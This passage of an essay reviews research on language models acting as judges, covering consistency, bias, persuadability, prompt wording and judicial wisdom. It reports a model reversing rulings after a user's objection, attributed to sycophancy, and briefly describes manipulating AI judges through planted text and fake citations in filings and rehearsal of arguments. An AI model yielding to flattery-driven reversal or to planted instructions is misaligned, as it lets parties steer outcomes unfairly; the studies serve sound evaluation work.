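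Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave unstable answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43% and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 50.4%. A lawyer who compared contradictory answers found no unsound reasoning in them. They differed only in the weight given to each argument. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare this instability to the conduct of James Shull, a Virginia judge who lost his job for tossing a coin in a custody case.

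At temperature zero, the model should choose the most likely token every time, yet its answers can still vary. One likely cause is rounding, though the companies don't disclose enough for anyone to be sure. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a very slightly different total, and a busy server may change the order from one run to the next. If two tokens are almost tied, that small difference can change which one the model chooses.

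The percentages look worse than they are in one respect, because the test used only cases that had split experienced judges and counted a 19–1 result the same as a 10–10 one. All three models are also obsolete. GPT-5 was fully consistent in the choice-of-law experiment, though that was an easier test. Most other recent measurements are of models grading written answers rather than deciding disputes. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports an average repeatability across 16 models of 0.94 on one set of grading tasks and 0.91 on a harder set, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.98 on both. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same 50 pairs of answers ten times at temperature zero. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 80% of the pairs, and on the rest it contradicted itself in about a third of comparisons.

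Newer models rule more consistently, and their remaining inconsistency is mostly in close cases. A court could therefore run each case file through a model 20 times and send every case with divided results to a human.

An AI judge could give the same ruling every time and still be wrong. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tests how well models read contracts. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all twelve times on 25 of the 30 items, but was wrong on four of those 25 and right on the other 21.

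Using models from different companies may not protect a court from shared error, because three models could give something closer to one opinion than to three independent ones. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's results, pairs of models agreed with each other 70–79% of the time, but each model agreed with the real court only 46–54% of the time. The models may share habits because they learned from similar texts, or the summaries, which an OpenAI model wrote, may have favoured one side on some questions. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* reports a similar result from a different task, in which three models and three people scored the quality of legal reasoning. The models' scores agreed with one another much more than the people's did, but matched the people's average only weakly.

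### Facts that should not matter

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of impartiality. The test used 177,100 versions of 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, made by changing facts that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age, or whether the court broadcast the trial online. At temperature zero, such a change altered the outcome in more than 15% of cases on average. For 14 of the 15 models tested at that setting, the changes pushed sentences in a consistent direction more often than chance would explain. The defendant's wealth affected the sentences given by many of the models, while the victim's age affected those given by only one.

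The biases often resembled those researchers have found in human courts. Where the defendant's sex made a difference, women generally got shorter sentences. People with rural household registration tended to get longer ones. Models whose sentences were closer to those the courts actually gave also showed more bias, as one would expect if they had learned both sentencing and bias from the same judgments.

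Less consistent models showed fewer statistically significant biases, but this probably doesn't mean they were fairer. If a model adds three months for rural defendants and its sentences otherwise vary by one month, the penalty is easy to see. If they vary by 20 months, a statistical test may miss it, though rural defendants still serve the extra three months. Reducing a model's randomness could therefore make it seem more biased.

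Most of the models in the study were small, had no reasoning trace and were poor at sentencing, missing the real sentences by more than five years on average. The study found no sign that later models were fairer, but it included few strong ones. By contrast, GPT-5 showed no significant sympathy effect in Posner and Saran's experiment. That is encouraging, but the experiment tested only one legally irrelevant factor in one dispute.

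Sierra Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of ChatGPT 5 for two human biases. The first is the virtuous victim effect, in which people judge someone's character more favorably after that person has been wronged. In one story, a student lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. Human subjects rated the student's character about 0.5 points higher on a nine-point scale when the classmate broke it. The models rated it 0.5 to 1.9 points higher, so on the whole they showed more of this bias than people did.

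The second tendency is the halo effect, in which prestige influences unrelated judgments. Most of the models showed less of it than people did. Human decision-makers had made prestigious companies pay about three times as much as ordinary ones for the same discrimination. Four of the models at most roughly doubled the award, while Gemini tripled it. This result is a little hard to interpret, because a famous firm is probably also a rich one, and American law sometimes allows higher damages against rich defendants. When an expert witness came from Ohio State instead of Yale, the models' rating of how likely they were to impose a death sentence rose by at most 0.6 points out of ten, compared with 1.5 for people.

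Liu ran each version only ten times, and the answers varied widely. Gemini's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million. Ten runs are too few to measure a small bias reliably when answers vary that much. All five models also now have successors.

A study led by the psychologist Pekka Santtila found the combination of low noise and persistent bias that the sentencing example illustrates. According to NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as jurors in sexual assault cases, varied less than human jurors and needed more convincing to find a defendant guilty. But they judged white defendants more harshly, and they believed more strongly in guilt when the complainant had gone to the authorities sooner, as human jurors also did. These models are obsolete too, so the finding is more useful as a warning that consistent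 decision-makers can still be biased than as a description of what courts could use today.

### The better advocate

Judges should be open to the parties' arguments, since it is unfair to decide a case before hearing both sides. But if the better lawyer can always win a judge over, anyone with a worse lawyer is treated unfairly. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured where models fall between prejudging a case and being too easily persuaded.

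They took 15 appeals on which judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models of varying skill acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 short arguments. Twenty set-ups of other models (and of some of the same ones) then decided the cases, each time with one advocate's argument for each side. The advocates took both sides at random, so if the quality of the argument made no difference, each would win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis define a judge's persuadability for a pair of advocates as

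persuadability = |wins of one − wins of the other| ÷ (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the result is 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25, the amount by which that advocate's 75% win rate exceeds an even split. On average, the stronger advocate won about 58–70% of the time, depending on the judge. The table shows the more extreme contest between the strongest and weakest advocates, and two checks on stability.

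| Model acting as judge | Wins for the strongest advocate | Gave its usual answer with no arguments | Ruling changed when the order was swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 97% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 93% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 92% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat 3.1 | 90% | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 72% | 58% |

A low persuadability score can reflect either independent judgement or an inability to tell arguments apart. GPT-5 nano looks the hardest to persuade for the second reason. Its ruling changed more than half the time when the same arguments appeared in the opposite order, and it gave up its original answer 82% of the time when it read an argument for only one side.

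Suttle and Lillis conclude that the order of the arguments affects every model, but this is doubtful for Gemini. A model that gives its usual answer 92% of the time can give different answers in up to 15% of pairs of runs by chance alone (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), which could explain why 11% of Gemini's rulings changed when the order was swapped. For Claude, the same calculation gives at most 6%, but 18% of rulings changed, so the order probably mattered. A court could easily guard against this by running each case in both orders and treating it as undecided if the rulings differ.

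Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% of cases when given the facts again with an argument for the other side, but in 55% when shown its earlier ruling followed by a user's objection. This weakness would matter if a losing party could ask for reconsideration. Suttle and Lillis attribute it to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained to be helpful to agree with the user. GPT-5.1, by contrast, was slightly more likely to keep its earlier ruling when shown it.

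It isn't clear how much of the persuasion was legitimate. Advocates who had seen the arguments from the real case did slightly better than otherwise identical ones who hadn't, so legal content had some effect. But two law graduates who compared the arguments did not share the AI judges' consistent view that GPT-4o was the worst advocate, and they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs. The study also included no human judges. A good barrister presumably beats a poor one more than half the time before human judges too, and until someone measures that on the same cases, 73% can't be called excessive.

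### Whether a trampoline is landscaping

American judges often give words in a contract or statute their ordinary meaning, and some have considered using language models to help find it. This is a narrower job than deciding cases, but a lot can still depend on how the question is worded. In a 2024 insurance case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a contractor's policy covered "landscaping", and dictionaries did not settle whether that included installing an in-ground trampoline. Judge Kevin Newsom, of a federal appeals court, asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" ordinarily means. In a separate opinion, he suggested that models could help with such questions because they learn from an enormous range of everyday writing. He tried it again in *U.S. v. Deleon*, on whether a robber who points a gun at someone has "physically restrained" that person, and described models as an extra aid alongside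 dictionaries.

Newsom suggests a more limited use of ChatGPT than critics sometimes imply. At a panel discussion reported by Harvard Law School, he said he would ask it only what a word such as "landscaping" generally means, and that judges should not ask it the question they have to decide, such as whether a trampoline is landscaping.

Waldon and colleagues replied that small edits to a prompt could easily change a model's interpretation. They also doubted that a model bases its answer on how people have used a word when asked what the word means. It more likely repeats what dictionaries and online discussions say, in which case it adds less to what dictionaries already provide than Newsom hoped.

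*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes. It asked about each dispute in nine ways, for example "is John covered", "is John not covered" and "do you agree that John is covered". Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same interpretation under all nine wordings. Purushothama and colleagues worry about "prompt shopping", where someone rephrases the question until the model gives the answer they want.

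That figure exaggerates the problem for good current models. Most of the 15 models were small, and some had not been trained to follow instructions. In one wording, the question is whether the reader disagrees that John is not covered, which would confuse many people. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test and now a very old one, gave the same interpretation under at least eight of the nine wordings in about half the disputes. With the plainest wording, its answers could predict the majority view of human respondents 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

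Newer commercial models may still be sensitive to wording. Carissa Chen, whose research the Harvard panel discussed, asked 16 of them 100 questions of interpretation, using more than 800,000 queries. She found that an irrelevant remark, such as a claim that red is the best colour in the world, could influence whether a model called a tomato a vegetable.

*Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) raises an objection that would still apply if models improved. It argues that inferring an ordinary meaning always requires discretionary choices, that applying a legal term is partly a moral and political act, and that crowdsourcing the meaning of law has no democratic legitimacy. On this view, a model that matched public opinion perfectly would make matters worse, because a judge could present a discretionary choice as a measurement.

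Their argument is strong against a judge who treats the model's answer as settling the case. It is weaker against Newsom's proposal, since dictionaries have no democratic mandate either and judges have long consulted them. In practice, though, a model's answer may depend on who wrote the question, whereas a dictionary entry is the same for both parties. Judges could reduce that problem by fixing several wordings of the question in advance and publishing all the answers. An AI judge would face the same problem in every case, because the parties' filings are part of its prompt.

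### Rehearsing against the judge

Lawyers have always studied the judges they appear before, but with an AI judge they might also be able to get a thousand decisions on the same case before the hearing. If the court uses a model that anyone can rent, the owner's lawyer could write 50 versions of the defence, run each one 20 times against the builder's claim, and file the version that wins most often.

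Some rehearsal is harmless or even useful, such as the pre-trial runs that D'Amato expected of his computer. It becomes a problem when a lawyer keeps the facts the same and changes only the wording. Suttle and Lillis found differences between models that a lawyer could exploit in this way. Gemini 3 Pro tended to favour the side that made fewer separate arguments, while the Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured the side that made more. Neither preference has anything to do with who should win, and a lawyer wouldn't need to know about it beforehand, because they would find it by trial and error.

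Rehearsing arguments on the court's model would be cheap, so it might help a builder without a lawyer as much as it helped a large firm. But a party who did not know about it, or whose opponent had a bigger computing budget, would be at a disadvantage unrelated to the merits. The court could make rehearsal less useful by using several models or changing them without notice, though secrecy about the model would make the court's rulings harder to inspect.

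A cruder form of manipulation is to plant text addressed to the model in a filing. Some evidence suggests that models can resist this. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), models grading answers largely ignored planted text when instructed to disregard claims about grading. Some became more accurate, apparently because they treated the planted text as a mark against the answer. Fake citations were more effective, changing about 30% of the verdicts. They are also harder to forbid with a general instruction, since filings are supposed to contain citations.

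## Judicial wisdom and departures from the rule

A judge could be accurate, candid, consistent and hard to manipulate, and still do a serious injustice by applying a rule to a case its drafters did not foresee. Avoiding this takes judicial wisdom, which is practical wisdom applied to judging. A wise judge sees what matters in a particular case and knows whether to apply a rule as written, read it in light of its purpose or make an exception. When the law allows more than one result, a wise judge also chooses well between them.

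Wisdom differs from accuracy, which means reaching the result the law requires and doesn't help a judge choose between two results the law allows. Intelligence isn't enough either, since a brilliant judge can write an ingenious argument for a cruel order. Wisdom also differs from leniency, because excusing one party usually leaves the other worse off. If a court takes pity on the owner of the bathroom and excuses them from paying the last £3,000, the builder loses that money. And a judge who acquits a hated defendant because the evidence is weak may be acting wisely even though the decision will be unpopular.

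### Aristotle, Solum and Dworkin

In book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle described practical wisdom as the ability to deliberate well about what is good for people and to act on the answer. It deals with particular situations as well as general truths, and people learn about particular situations through experience. He thought this was why a young person can be very good at geometry but not practically wise. He also distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, which is skill in reaching any goal, good or bad. In his view, nobody can be practically wise without also being good, so a judge who used great skill to favour a friend would be clever but not wise.

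In book V, Aristotle explained why law needs this kind of judgement. Laws have to be general, and no general wording suits every case it covers. When the wording gives a wrong result in a case the lawmaker did not foresee, the judge should decide as the lawmaker would have if present. Aristotle called this equity, and compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to fit the shape of a stone. A judge using equity is finishing the lawmaker's job, and so needs some idea of what the lawmaker was trying to do and cannot override a law just because it seems unfair.

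The American legal theorist Lawrence Solum built a theory of judging on these ideas in *Virtue Jurisprudence* (2003). His virtuous judge has courage, self-control, an even temper, intelligence, practical wisdom and a sense of justice that includes respect for the law. He defines a lawful decision as one that such a judge would characteristically make in the circumstances. This reverses the usual view that judges are good because their rulings are right. Solum's definition explains how a ruling can be right when no rule dictates it, but it is hard to use as a test because we mostly identify good judges by their rulings.

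Ronald Dworkin's ideal judge needs to have read a great deal but needs no particular experience of life. In *Hard Cases* (1975) and *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin imagined Hercules, a judge of superhuman learning and patience who looks for the principles that best fit and justify the law as a whole. Hercules can treat a few past decisions as mistakes, but not many. For example, the principle that a builder always gets the price less the cost of repairs would make the heating case a mistake, because that contractor got nothing. If two sets of principles fit well enough, Hercules applies the morally better one.

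Hercules never departs from the law, because the principles he finds are part of it. A language model can read far more law than any human judge, but in Hercules's job that helps mostly with fit. Choosing the morally better principle takes judgement on which people disagree, and Dworkin wrote that no "electronic magician" could turn his arguments into a program whose verdicts everyone would accept.

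### A murderer's inheritance and a park without vehicles

In 1882 a sixteen-year-old New Yorker, Elmer Palmer, poisoned his grandfather, whose will left him most of the estate. He apparently feared the old man would change it. The will was valid, and New York's statute on wills made no exception for murderers. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), the New York Court of Appeals ruled five to two that Elmer could not inherit. Judge Earl wrote for the majority that the legislature could not have intended such a result, and that nobody may profit from their own wrong. Judge Gray dissented, arguing that the legislature had set out exactly how a will could be revoked. The criminal law had already punished Elmer, and Gray thought the court had no power to punish him again by taking his property.

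Aristotle's account supports the majority, since the people who drafted the rules about signatures and witnesses were not thinking of poisoners. Dworkin discussed the case to show that principles such as Earl's are themselves law, so he would say the majority applied the law and did not need to correct it. Solum's test is less helpful because Earl and Gray both seem conscientious, and a virtuous judge might well share Gray's worry about courts inventing extra punishments.

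The other standard example comes from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. A rule banning vehicles from a park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that judges must decide such borderline cases on grounds other than the meaning of the word. Lon Fuller replied that a rule's purpose matters even in cases that look plain. Suppose some citizens want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but the council may never have meant to exclude it.

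Posner and Saran cite an experiment by Engel and McAdams (2024), who asked GPT whether objects such as bicycles and skateboards count as vehicles. Its answers matched people's reasonably well. This is useful, but deciding what counts as a vehicle is the easier half of the problem. Everyone agrees that an ambulance is a vehicle, yet almost nobody wants to fine its driver. A bicycle is a harder case because the answer depends on the purpose of the rule. Cyclists do no harm if the council wanted a quiet park, but they might if it wanted small children to run about safely. Aristotle's judge would ask what the council would have said, which doesn't settle the case if its members would have disagreed. Dworkin's judge would have to decide which purpose better justifies the rule.

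Sometimes it is wiser to apply a harsh rule as it stands. Suppose nomination papers for a local election are due at noon, and a candidate arrives at 12:04 because her train broke down. Excluding her is hard on her and on the people who wanted to vote for her, and letting her in seems to hurt nobody. But the next candidate might be nine minutes late because her child is sick. Officials would then have to guess which excuses a court will accept, and the losing party would suspect the judge of favouring its opponents. A wise judge would probably enforce the deadline, admit that the result is harsh, and leave it to the legislature to add a grace period.

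Whoever set the deadline knew that some people would miss it for good reasons, and accepted this as a consequence of having one. In Elmer's case, by contrast, New York's legislature had not thought about murderers. So when a judge departs from a rule, it helps to ask whether the lawmakers overlooked this kind of case or accepted it.

### Law or justice, but not both

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested how language models handle this tension. They ran six experiments with short written scenarios and collected about 50,000 decisions from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

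The people balanced law against justice, but the models did not. When Katz and Zamir told the models to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasons. When told to decide by justice, the models disregarded the legal rules.

Suppose a builder's contract gives homeowners 14 days to report bathroom defects in writing. One owner reports a leak on day 15, after two weeks in hospital, and another reports the same kind of leak after three months, with no excuse. A judge who balances law and justice would probably accept the first complaint and reject the second. A judge who looked only at the contract would reject both, and one who looked only at whether the builder did bad work would accept both.

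With such a system, whoever writes the instruction largely settles the question before any case arrives. A ministry that put "apply the law" in the prompt would be deciding against the owner in hospital and everyone like her. The instruction would be another general rule made by people who can't foresee the cases, the kind Aristotle wanted judges to be able to correct.

Giving reasons and reading precedents affected the people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. The models became somewhat less formalist when Katz and Zamir asked them to consider sympathy for a party or to predict what judges would do, but they were still far more rigid than people.

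These results cast some doubt on an explanation by Posner and Saran for GPT-4o's formalism. They suggested that models learn an "official story" from texts in which judges merely apply the law, and that respect for formal law is "part of its bones". But GPT-4o was one of the models that dropped the rules when told to do justice, so its formalism looks more like an assumption about how someone in the role of judge should behave. The models may also have taken each instruction too literally, whereas people assumed that the other consideration still mattered.

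All three models have successors, but newer models are not obviously more flexible, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the designers' answer every time in the choice-of-law case.

Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, which summarises Katz's research, describes a similar gap in contract disputes. People sometimes waived their rights, or even shared a loss, when the other side was in real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and it treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally right.

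Models also differ a good deal from one another. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* compares the advice of five AI systems on whether to break a contract when a more profitable opportunity comes along. For example, a builder might abandon one bathroom for a job that pays £5,000 more, and give the first owner the extra £1,000 needed to hire someone else. The builder is £4,000 better off and the owner loses no money, but the builder has broken a promise. When the prompt did not identify the user as a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Gemini Pro did so 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The systems were giving advice, not deciding cases, but the results suggest that a court choosing between them would also be choosing how much weight to give to keeping a promise.

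The gap between models and people could also close because people change. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* contrasts "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgement, with "codified justice", and predicts that AI adjudication will encourage a shift towards codified justice. If people got used to quick, uniform rulings, they might stop expecting a court to listen to the owner who was in hospital.

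### What counts as reasonable

Judges need practical wisdom more often to apply standards than to make exceptions, because so much of the law depends on what was "reasonable". Recent studies have compared models' judgments of reasonableness with those of ordinary people.

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, used nearly 10,000 simulated decisions to repeat three published experiments on how laypeople judge negligence, consent and contracts. Because a model's earlier answers do not carry over to a new session, Arbel could treat each session as a new subject and randomly assign it one version of a story.

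The models reproduced some patterns in lay judgment that a reader of legal textbooks would not expect. Textbooks often explain negligence by costs and benefits. On that view, a shop is careless if it fails to buy a £100 mat that would prevent a 1% chance of a £20,000 injury, because the expected loss of £200 exceeds the price of the mat. Laypeople give more weight to what others normally do, and the models did too. Like people, the models treated hidden fees as more enforceable than fair.

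However, they were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at judging how much each one matters. They exaggerated some effects and understated others. This is a serious limitation in a judge, because in many hard cases both sides agree on the relevant factors and disagree only about their weight.

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions with numerical answers to 26 models, 20 times each, and to 500 people. About half of the people gave the figure they thought reasonable, and the rest gave the figure they thought ideal. The models' answers did not differ significantly from the people's on how many weeks a building project may reasonably overrun. They differed on most other questions, though often only moderately. The table gives the median answers to some of those questions.

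| Reasonable amount | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the models broadly track human judgement but may lean towards governments and companies. They also say that the models' typical answer was never wildly different from people's, which is hard to accept when the two answers are 90 days and 10 days.

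Some of this lean may come from legal knowledge. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, so the models may have been reproducing a rule where people were guessing. Legal knowledge could also explain why nearly every model gave 24 hours as the notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, since many American states require exactly that. Patel and colleagues think it unlikely that the answers to their questions appear in the models' training data, but the answers to these two probably do. Recalling the law would be fairly useful in a lawyer, but it would make a juror a poor guide to community opinion.

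The worry that the models treat a standard like a rule is justified. Twenty-four hours may be a sensible default, but reasonable notice is shorter when water is coming through the ceiling than when the boiler needs its annual check. The questions mentioned no such circumstances, so the study measured the models' defaults and could not show whether the models would adjust them.

The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of men, white people, people over 44 and graduates. The average similarity score was 0.702 for men and 0.695 for women, for example. Purushothama and colleagues studied a different task, legal interpretation, and found at best a moderate correlation between models' judgements and people's.

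Even a perfect correlation with lay opinion would not amount to wisdom, because ordinary people can be wrong about what is reasonable. Arbel makes the more modest proposal that judges consult the models as a kind of dictionary of lay opinion and justify any departure from it. The judge would still decide, but it would be easier to see when the judge's idea of common sense differs from most people's.

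### Error or wisdom

Departures from the law are harder to assess, because the same ruling can look like a mistake or like good judgement. In the war-crimes appeal, many judges went against the precedent and reversed the remorseful defendant's conviction. In the choice-of-law case, some let an injured passenger avoid a cap on her damages. Those who think judges should follow the law will say that sympathy or confusion led these judges to err. On this view, the legislature had already made the choice, and a similar claimant might fare worse before a judge who respected it.

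Posner and Saran, by contrast, suggest that the "apparent weakness" of human judges is really a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral or social results. Their blog post *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* describes such departures as essential features of the judicial process. The language model Claude drafted the post, and they lightly edited it.

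Their main evidence is that GPT-4o decided like the law students. They argue that if GPT-4o were a better judge than the professionals, the students would be too, which they think is absurd. The University of Chicago Law School reports that Posner asked an audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

Most people wouldn't, but perhaps for other reasons. Students have never run a trial, assessed a lying witness or persuaded two hostile parties to settle. They could lack those skills and still be as good as judges at reading a file and applying a precedent, which was all the experiment required. The argument also assumes that judges learned to depart from precedent by becoming wiser, but long experience can also teach people bad habits.

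The same disagreement arises over bail in New York, where many judges considered public safety and the seriousness of the crime as well as the risk of flight. A formalist sees judges undermining a law meant to exclude the first two factors. Posner and Saran reply that a realist could see this as a normal part of the legal system, in which judges adapt statutes to avoid absurd or unpopular results. But a judge who jails someone to avoid criticism is avoiding an unpopular result without acting wisely.

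The choice-of-law data also fit both readings. Under Wyoming's rule, the share of judges who applied the cap was 8 percentage points below the share who should have. Under South Dakota's standard, it was 17 points below. Posner and Saran suggest that the standard gave judges "cover" for doing justice, or perhaps required them to do it. But a standard is also harder to apply, so one would expect more mistakes. With only 13 judges in Wyoming, the 8-point gap is one judge.

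A departure from the rule is easier to defend if the lawmakers overlooked the case than if they accepted it. A legislature that caps damages for pain and suffering knows that the cap will affect only people with large claims. The cap was meant to apply to people like the injured passenger, so a judge who avoided it for her sake was disagreeing with the legislature rather than correcting an oversight. A judge in South Dakota has a better defence, because the standard left some choice open. Criminal courts normally consider remorse like the general's when they set the sentence. In a real case, a merciful judge could have reduced his sentence without disturbing the conviction, but the experiment allowed only a vote to uphold or reverse.

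Better experiments could separate mistakes from deliberate departures. Researchers could ask judges to state the facts and the law before deciding. A judge who gets them wrong has made a mistake, even if the result is just, while one who gets them right and then rules contrary to the law has done so on purpose. Researchers could also give some judges a week, a clerk and a colleague to discuss the case with, which should reduce mistakes but not principled exceptions. And they could vary how unjust the legally correct result would be. The passenger's losses came to $750,000, so a cap of $700,000 would hardly matter to her, but a cap of $50,000 would leave most of her losses uncompensated. Judges who care about full compensation should therefore avoid the lower cap more often, a difference that confusion about where the parties lived should not produce.

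Even a deliberate departure may be unwise, and counting how many judges agree with it can't show whether it is. One good sign is that the judge can defend the departure in public as a principle for later cases. The majority in *Riggs v. Palmer* did this, and most American states have since passed laws that stop killers from inheriting from their victims. The judges in the war-crimes experiment never mentioned the defendant's character, so nobody could examine or answer whatever reasons they had.

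Posner and Saran point out that an AI that copied human judges perfectly would decide cases like a realist but write opinions like a formalist, and they find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting that. A better goal for developers would be an AI that made exceptions openly, as Judge Earl did, though it would reproduce only some of what human judges do.

### Whether wisdom requires a human life

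Some people think that no AI could be wise, however it was trained. They argue that judges need practical wisdom in hard cases, and that this wisdom depends on perceiving what matters in particular people's lives. They also argue that people can acquire this perception only by living a human life, which an AI has not done. If all these premises are true, an AI can't be a wise judge.

The first premise limits the conclusion, because many disputes over unpaid invoices call for little wisdom. But a hard case can look routine. The papers in Elmer Palmer's case, for example, would have included an ordinary, valid will. An AI that handled only routine cases would still need enough judgement to recognise when a case wasn't routine and pass it to a human.

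The Delft philosopher Janna van Grunsven supports the second premise and part of the third in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* (2026). The paper builds on Iris Murdoch's idea that being good depends on seeing other people justly. A parent who feels a child shivering wraps her up without first inferring that she is cold. We learn to perceive others this way by living among them, and we can improve, as when a non-autistic parent gradually learns to understand an autistic child's movements. Van Grunsven thinks that law at its best helps people see one another more fully, and that AI adjudication threatens this.

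She acknowledges that the view depends on a disputed philosophy of mind. It makes little sense if, as some philosophers have held, perception only supplies neutral information to a separate reasoning process. She also says that people fail to see others properly all the time, and that autistic, disabled and Black people, among others, suffer for it. So living a human life is not enough to make someone a good judge of other people's lives. Her argument is also weaker for cases decided on documents, where a human arbitrator never sees the builder or the owner either.

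The third premise is the most doubtful. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi et al., 2024) compares several psychological theories of wisdom. Some define wisdom partly as what people gain by reflecting on their own lives. If they are right, an AI without a life can't be wise, but we can infer very little from that about how good its rulings would be. Other theories define wisdom by how a person reasons, such as whether they recognise the limits of their knowledge and look for other points of view. On those theories, life experience is one way to learn wisdom, and there might be others.

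Judges already rule on lives very different from their own. A judge who has never faced eviction can learn what it is like from witnesses, colleagues and novels, and language models are trained on many novels. A critic could reply that the judge has at least been cold, frightened or ashamed, and can work from that experience. Arbel's results fit this reply quite well, because models that had learned about human concerns only at second hand might identify what matters to people but not reliably judge how much it matters. The results don't prove it, though, since poor calibration with numbers could cause the same weakness.

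Johnson and colleagues describe wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that calculation can't solve, such as weighing values that have no common scale. Some strategies, often rules of thumb, address the problem directly. Others, which they call metacognitive, manage the first kind by checking what information is missing, choosing between rules of thumb that conflict, and noticing when a result makes no sense. In one of their examples, a leading cardiologist consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. Trusting her own judgement and relying on someone else's knowledge are both usually good advice, but here she has to choose between them.

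This account suggests what went wrong in Katz and Zamir's experiments. The models could follow either of two sensible rules of thumb, "apply the rule" and "avoid injustice", but they lacked a way to detect the conflict between them and choose which should give way in the case at hand. The cause might be a lack of life experience, but it might also be a gap in training that developers could fill.

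The fourth premise is true of today's models in the ordinary sense, but an AI judge could have experience of another kind. It could learn how its rulings turned out, such as whether a custody arrangement lasted or whether a tenant given more time to pay did so. Human judges seldom find out. The AI judge would still never have struggled to pay rent itself. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, discusses a related argument that law relies on first-person moral judgement, but he mainly asks whether law made by machines could be legitimate even if their reasoning were perfect.

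Johnson and colleagues propose training a model first to recognise when a situation calls for a strategy such as intellectual humility, and then to apply it. They also hope that wiser machines would be safer, because people who reason this way tend to care more about the common good. That link may not hold for machines. Aristotle would have said that a swindler can also use the ability to see a dispute from every side, and some of the theories Johnson and colleagues review require good values as well as good reasoning. They also acknowledge that a human assessor may like a model's answer for the wrong reasons. A model trained on such assessments could learn to write humble, balanced opinions without getting better at deciding when to depart from a rule.

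## How judicial wisdom could be tested

Judicial wisdom is hard to test because the examiner has to decide whether an exception to the rule was a good one, which takes the same judgement that the test is supposed to measure. No program can check a ruling's wisdom the way a computer can check a mathematical proof, line by line and regardless of how well it reads. Suppose an AI judge excuses the owner who was in hospital and reported her leak a day after the 14-day deadline. A strict examiner will mark the ruling as a mistake, while a lenient one might give full marks for accepting any excuse.

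Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, often cover only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train a model specifically to score well on them (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A high score in mathematics is therefore poor evidence about how a model would treat the owner in hospital.

Examiners can still test the parts of wisdom that most thoughtful people agree on, and they can test one another. Courts do surprisingly little of either kind of testing with human judges.

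### Assessing human judges

Choi and Gulati (2004), in *Choosing the Next Supreme Court Justice*, write that hardly anyone looks systematically at a US Supreme Court candidate's record as an appeal judge. In their account, the president usually calls the candidate highly qualified, the press mentions her law school and perhaps quotes a classmate, and people then argue about abortion and the death penalty.

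Poland is more methodical in choosing members of its National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. Candidates must be qualified lawyers with five years' experience. They answer 50 questions, write a judgment in two hours and attend an interview. Only the interview assesses personal qualities, and it is worth 30 of the 230 points.

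Choi and Gulati proposed a "tournament" of judges. They ranked 98 federal appeal judges by how many opinions they published in 1998–2000, how often other courts cited those opinions, and how independent the judges were of colleagues and political sponsors. Judge Richard Posner (father of Eric Posner, who ran the war-crimes experiment on GPT-4o) published 269 opinions, against an average of 98. His standing on citations depended on which of three reasonable counts they used. Courts outside his circuit cited his opinions 1,406 times, against an average of 417. But he came fourth when they counted only citations to each judge's twenty most-cited opinions, and he was barely above average in citations per majority opinion, at 5.5 against 5.1.

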